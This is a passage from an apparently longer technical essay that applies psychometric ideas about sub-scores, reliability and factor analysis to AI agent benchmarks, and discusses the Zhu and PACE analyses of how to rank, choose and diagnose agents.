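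Sub-scores on educational tests often add nothing to the total score. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 tests, 16 of which had no sub-score that added anything. In simulations, a sub-score needed about 20 questions and a true correlation with the other sub-scores below about 0.85 to be worth adding. In one test of computer and information skills, experts had identified seven areas of performance, but factor analysis found only one factor, and the test now reports only an overall score. Agent benchmarks could easily have the same problem when their designers draw up the list of abilities.

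Sinharay and colleagues also show that short sub-scores can be a poor basis for decisions, because a person's stronger subject on one form of a test is often not the stronger one on another. They divided a test for prospective teachers into three roughly equivalent forms, each with 10 mathematics and 10 science questions. On the first form, 384 people scored 8 out of 10 in mathematics and 4 out of 10 in science. Only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science on the second form, and even that overstates the consistency, because the mathematics questions were easier on average. Among the 373 people with the opposite pattern on the first form, 49% did better in science on the second. The science score on one form correlated at 0.42 with the science score on another, but at 0.50 with the other form's total.

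Measurement error lowers the correlation between two sub-scores, so a modest correlation isn't evidence that they are distinct. Meijer, Boevé and colleagues (2017), in *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education*, split a psychology exam into factual knowledge and conceptual understanding. The two scores correlated at only 0.54, but their reliabilities were 0.52 and 0.58. Without measurement error the correlation would be about 0.98, and neither sub-score was worth reporting.

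The rule gives a rough idea of how much data a recovery score needs. In the earlier example, true recovery rates averaged 50% and had a standard deviation of 10 points across agents. The recovery rate then has a reliability of 0.29 with 10 errors per agent and 0.76 with 80. If the total has a reliability of 0.95, the recovery rate becomes worth reporting at about 40 errors per agent when its true correlation with the total is 0.80, and at about 150 when that correlation is 0.95.

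### Separate factors and useful sub-scores

A test can have two factors without having sub-scores worth reporting. *Polish translation and validation of the student satisfaction and self-confidence in learning* analysed 827 students' answers to a questionnaire. A model with separate factors for satisfaction and self-confidence fitted better than a model with one factor. But the total score was a better guide to both than the sub-scores, because it explained 80% of the variance in satisfaction and 90% in self-confidence, while the sub-scores had reliabilities of about 0.71.

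A sub-score can also be worth reporting when factor analysis suggests a single factor. In the six-score battery, the combined score from the two planning tests has a reliability of 0.78, and by Haberman's rule it is worth reporting if the abilities correlate below about 0.80. Kaiser's rule and the usual form of parallel analysis would still suggest a single factor for any correlation between 0.5 and 0.8.

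*Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's rule treats estimated reliabilities and correlations as if they were exact. With 50 agents, the estimate of a true correlation of 0.80 has a standard error of at least 0.05. An error of that size in either direction would change the 0.61 in the example to 0.53 or 0.69, and 0.69 is almost as high as the sub-score's 0.70. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to test whether a sub-score's advantage could be due to chance.

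The answer depends on the choice of agents, too. Take the two generations of models with five unrelated skills again, and suppose each skill's score has twice as much noise as true variation within a generation. With both generations pooled, a sub-score has a reliability of 0.71 and the total explains 77% of the variance in the true skill, so the rule rejects the sub-score. Within one generation, the figures are 0.33 and 7%, and the rule accepts it. A buyer comparing this year's agents should therefore apply the rule to this year's agents. (A reliability of 0.33 is still poor. The rule says which of two guides is better, and both may be bad.)

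As an alternative to reporting a sub-score alone or omitting it, Sinharay and colleagues recommend reporting a weighted average of the sub-score and the total. In their example, an imaginary candidate scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics but close to average overall. The candidate's estimated true mathematics score is 13.1 based on the mathematics score alone, 18.3 based on the total alone, and 14.4 based on the weighted average. On that test, only the mathematics sub-score was worth reporting by itself, but the weighted average did better than both the sub-score and the total in all four subjects.

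A benchmark could do the same with noisy recovery rates, but it should also publish the raw rates. The averaged rates all include the total score, so a factor analysis of them would make the abilities look more alike than they are.

Benchmark builders can also estimate a sub-score's value before they collect large-scale data. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) approximates this value as 1.15 + 0.51r₁ − 0.67r₂, where r₁ is the sub-score's reliability and r₂ is its true correlation with the rest of the test. A result above 1 means the sub-score is worth reporting. In an exam for trainee doctors, a sub-score with a reliability of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.41 easily exceeded this threshold, while one with 0.73 and 0.97 fell below it. The equation came from simulations of licensing exams, so it is only a starting point for agents.

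### One factor, but better predictions from three

Zhu asked whether benchmarks based on paid work measure anything that other benchmarks don't. The July 2026 scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under the same conditions. Of 421 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with enough scores, 96 had results on all twelve benchmarks. The four benchmarks Zhu calls economic cover professional tasks, work in a computer terminal, customer service with tools, and banking procedures. The other eight test science, knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions.

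Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analysing the data. Parallel analysis kept one factor before and after adjustment for release date, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also found one factor, but its scores came from Artificial Analysis too, so the two results are not independent.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same factor after the date adjustment, with loadings between 0.50 and 1.01. But "economic" would be a doubtful name for that factor, because a harder set of terminal tasks, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, also loaded on it at 0.82, and a general-knowledge test that penalises made-up answers loaded at 0.69.

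Release date explained about half of the variance in the first of the three factors. Adjusting every benchmark for date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points was just under the 15-point threshold Zhu had specified, and its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7. When the analysis included only one configuration for each of the 89 models, the drop was 24.1 points. Newer models clearly score higher on the first factor, but these data can't show how much of it would remain among models of the same age.

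The 74.5% probably understates how dominant the general dimension is. The three unrotated factors have sums of squared loadings of 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, but the second eigenvalue of the full correlation matrix is only 0.91, and a second dimension of shared variance can't be much larger than that. The first factor must therefore be at an angle to the largest dimension of shared variance. That dimension would account for roughly 83% to 91% of the common variance, and the angle would explain why the first factor alone predicted the economic scores so badly, with an R² of 0.11 compared with 0.77 for a simple average of the benchmarks.

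When Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks, three factors gave an R² of 0.81, against 0.77 for the average. The advantage grew with four or five factors and was slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks than for the economic ones. The average therefore doesn't capture all of the structure in the scores, but nothing suggests that the missing structure is specific to paid work. Some of the gain may come from similarity between benchmarks, since two of the twelve consist of terminal tasks and two come from the same family of customer-service tests. Zhu acknowledges that holding out all four economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test.

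The two results are compatible because they use different thresholds. In the invented battery, for example, if the abilities correlate at 0.6, the second eigenvalue is 0.87, close to Zhu's 0.91, and parallel analysis keeps one factor. But the average of the other five scores predicts one planning score with an R² of 0.35, and giving the other planning score extra weight raises this to 0.45. The retention rule discards the extra information in the other planning score, but a prediction can use it if the estimated weights are accurate enough.

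The three factors' advantage over the average held for linear regression but reversed for methods based on decision trees. These methods approximate a straight line with a series of steps and have to learn each step from the data. Learning to combine three factors this way takes more data than learning one line from the average, and the methods had fewer than 96 examples. The reversal is more likely to reflect the small sample than a lack of structure in the scores, but it shows that the gain is fragile.

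Zhu concludes that leaderboards should report benchmarks separately as well as in one index, and that buyers should compare models released at about the same time. Both recommendations seem reasonable. The gain of 4 percentage points is a good reason to keep separate benchmark scores, but it doesn't justify naming an ability after them.

### Predicting agent scores from ordinary questions

Scores on one kind of test may predict scores on another even if the two tests measure different things. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) is a good case for examining this. It predicted how 14 models would do on four agent benchmarks from their answers to 100 ordinary questions, which cost less than 1% as much as running the agents.

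The questions came from a pool of nearly 60,000 across 19 benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, Song and colleagues selected questions on which success correlated with a high agent score, giving some preference to those that reflected the main patterns in the whole pool. They then fitted a regression to predict the agent score from the selected questions. To test it, they left out one model at a time, repeated both steps with the other 13, and predicted the missing score.

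| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

PACE's small error on SWE-bench Verified partly reflects how close together the models' scores were. A simpler method that Song and colleagues tried had an average error of 2.8 points there, but its rank correlation was only 0.15. Rank correlations and the share of pairs in the right order are better measures of success. PACE does fairly well on both, and a developer could use it to decide which versions of a model to test in full.

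The selected items don't look much like agent work. SWE-bench Verified contains no images, but 63 of the 100 items used to predict scores on it came from a set of visual puzzles and a set of questions about pictures of web pages. Only 7 involved writing code. Song and colleagues suggest that the coding items don't separate the models because most of them can already handle those items. At most three items for any of the four agent benchmarks involved recovery from errors.

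Song and colleagues interpret the questions selected for each agent benchmark as a profile of what that benchmark requires, but chance could have shaped the selections. If 60,000 independent questions had nothing to do with agent work, the 100 most correlated with the agent scores would still have correlations of about 0.8 across 13 models. Testing on the fourteenth model protects the accuracy figures from this problem, but not the interpretation of the selected questions.

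Predictability therefore isn't enough to show a shared construct. Newer, larger or better trained models tend to do well on both visual puzzles and bug fixes, and this alone could explain why the regression predicts agent scores. A simple average over the 19 benchmarks would be a useful comparison. If it predicted agent scores equally well, the prediction would rest on general capability, whatever that consists of. Training a model only on visual puzzles would be more informative, because its bug fixing should also improve if both tests measure the same ability.

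Testing models with unusual training also helps to separate the two possibilities. A prediction based on a shared ability should hold for a model trained mainly for coding, but one based on what most models happen to have in common could fail. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models unlike those they used, and advise updating their set of models regularly.

### Ranking agents, choosing one and finding what to fix

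The value of a total score depends on what the user wants to do with it. The battery gives a rough idea of the differences. The table shows how often the higher-scoring of two agents would be the more capable one, assuming that abilities and errors are normally distributed. The planning score combines the two planning tests.

| Which agent is better at | Total, φ = 0.9 | Planning score, φ = 0.9 | Total, φ = 0.5 | Planning score, φ = 0.5 |
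|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent work in general | 89% | 82% | 80% | 71% |
| Planning | 87% | 84% | 78% | 84% |

In both cases, the total is the best choice for ranking agents in general. It is also good enough for following progress over several years, because the differences between agents are large over that span. The percentages in the table are averages over all pairs, including very unequal ones, so the order of neighbours on a leaderboard is much less certain.

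Choosing an agent for a particular job is harder. If the abilities correlate at 0.9, the total is a slightly better guide to planning than the planning score is, but if they correlate at 0.5, the planning score is better. *Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008) shows that when a sub-score is added to the total to forecast an outside result, such as success in the job, R² can't rise by more than the reliability of the part of the sub-score that the total doesn't predict. For planning in the battery, that reliability is 0.26 if the abilities correlate at 0.9 and 0.64 if they correlate at 0.5, and the actual increase in R² will usually be well below it.

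A total is also least trustworthy for agents with uneven skills, since two agents with the same average can have different success rates. A buyer would do better to use the total to shortlist recent agents, then test those agents on a sample of the actual work in the scaffold the buyer plans to use. The buyer could combine the results into an index with their own weights. If the job can't be done without a certain skill, a minimum score for that skill makes more sense than a weight.

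Developers who want to know what to fix learn almost nothing from a total score. They need to compare sub-scores, but differences between sub-scores are noisier than the sub-scores themselves. In the battery, the difference between an agent's planning and recovery scores has a reliability of only 0.26 if φ is 0.9. An agent that looks relatively worse at recovery would then actually be relatively worse about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If φ is 0.5, the 67% rises to about 80%.

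Developers can reduce this noise more easily than buyers can, because they can run their own agent on the same kind of task hundreds of times. They also don't always need to compare it with other agents. If every agent ignores evidence that contradicts its plan, a score for revising plans won't separate the agents and will fail Haberman's rule, but it will still identify a fault that developers should want to fix. For fixing faults, a narrow count such as "repeated a payment after a timeout in 12 of 200 runs" is more useful than a broad recovery score, because the developer can change the retry logic, rerun the same 200 cases and see whether the count falls.
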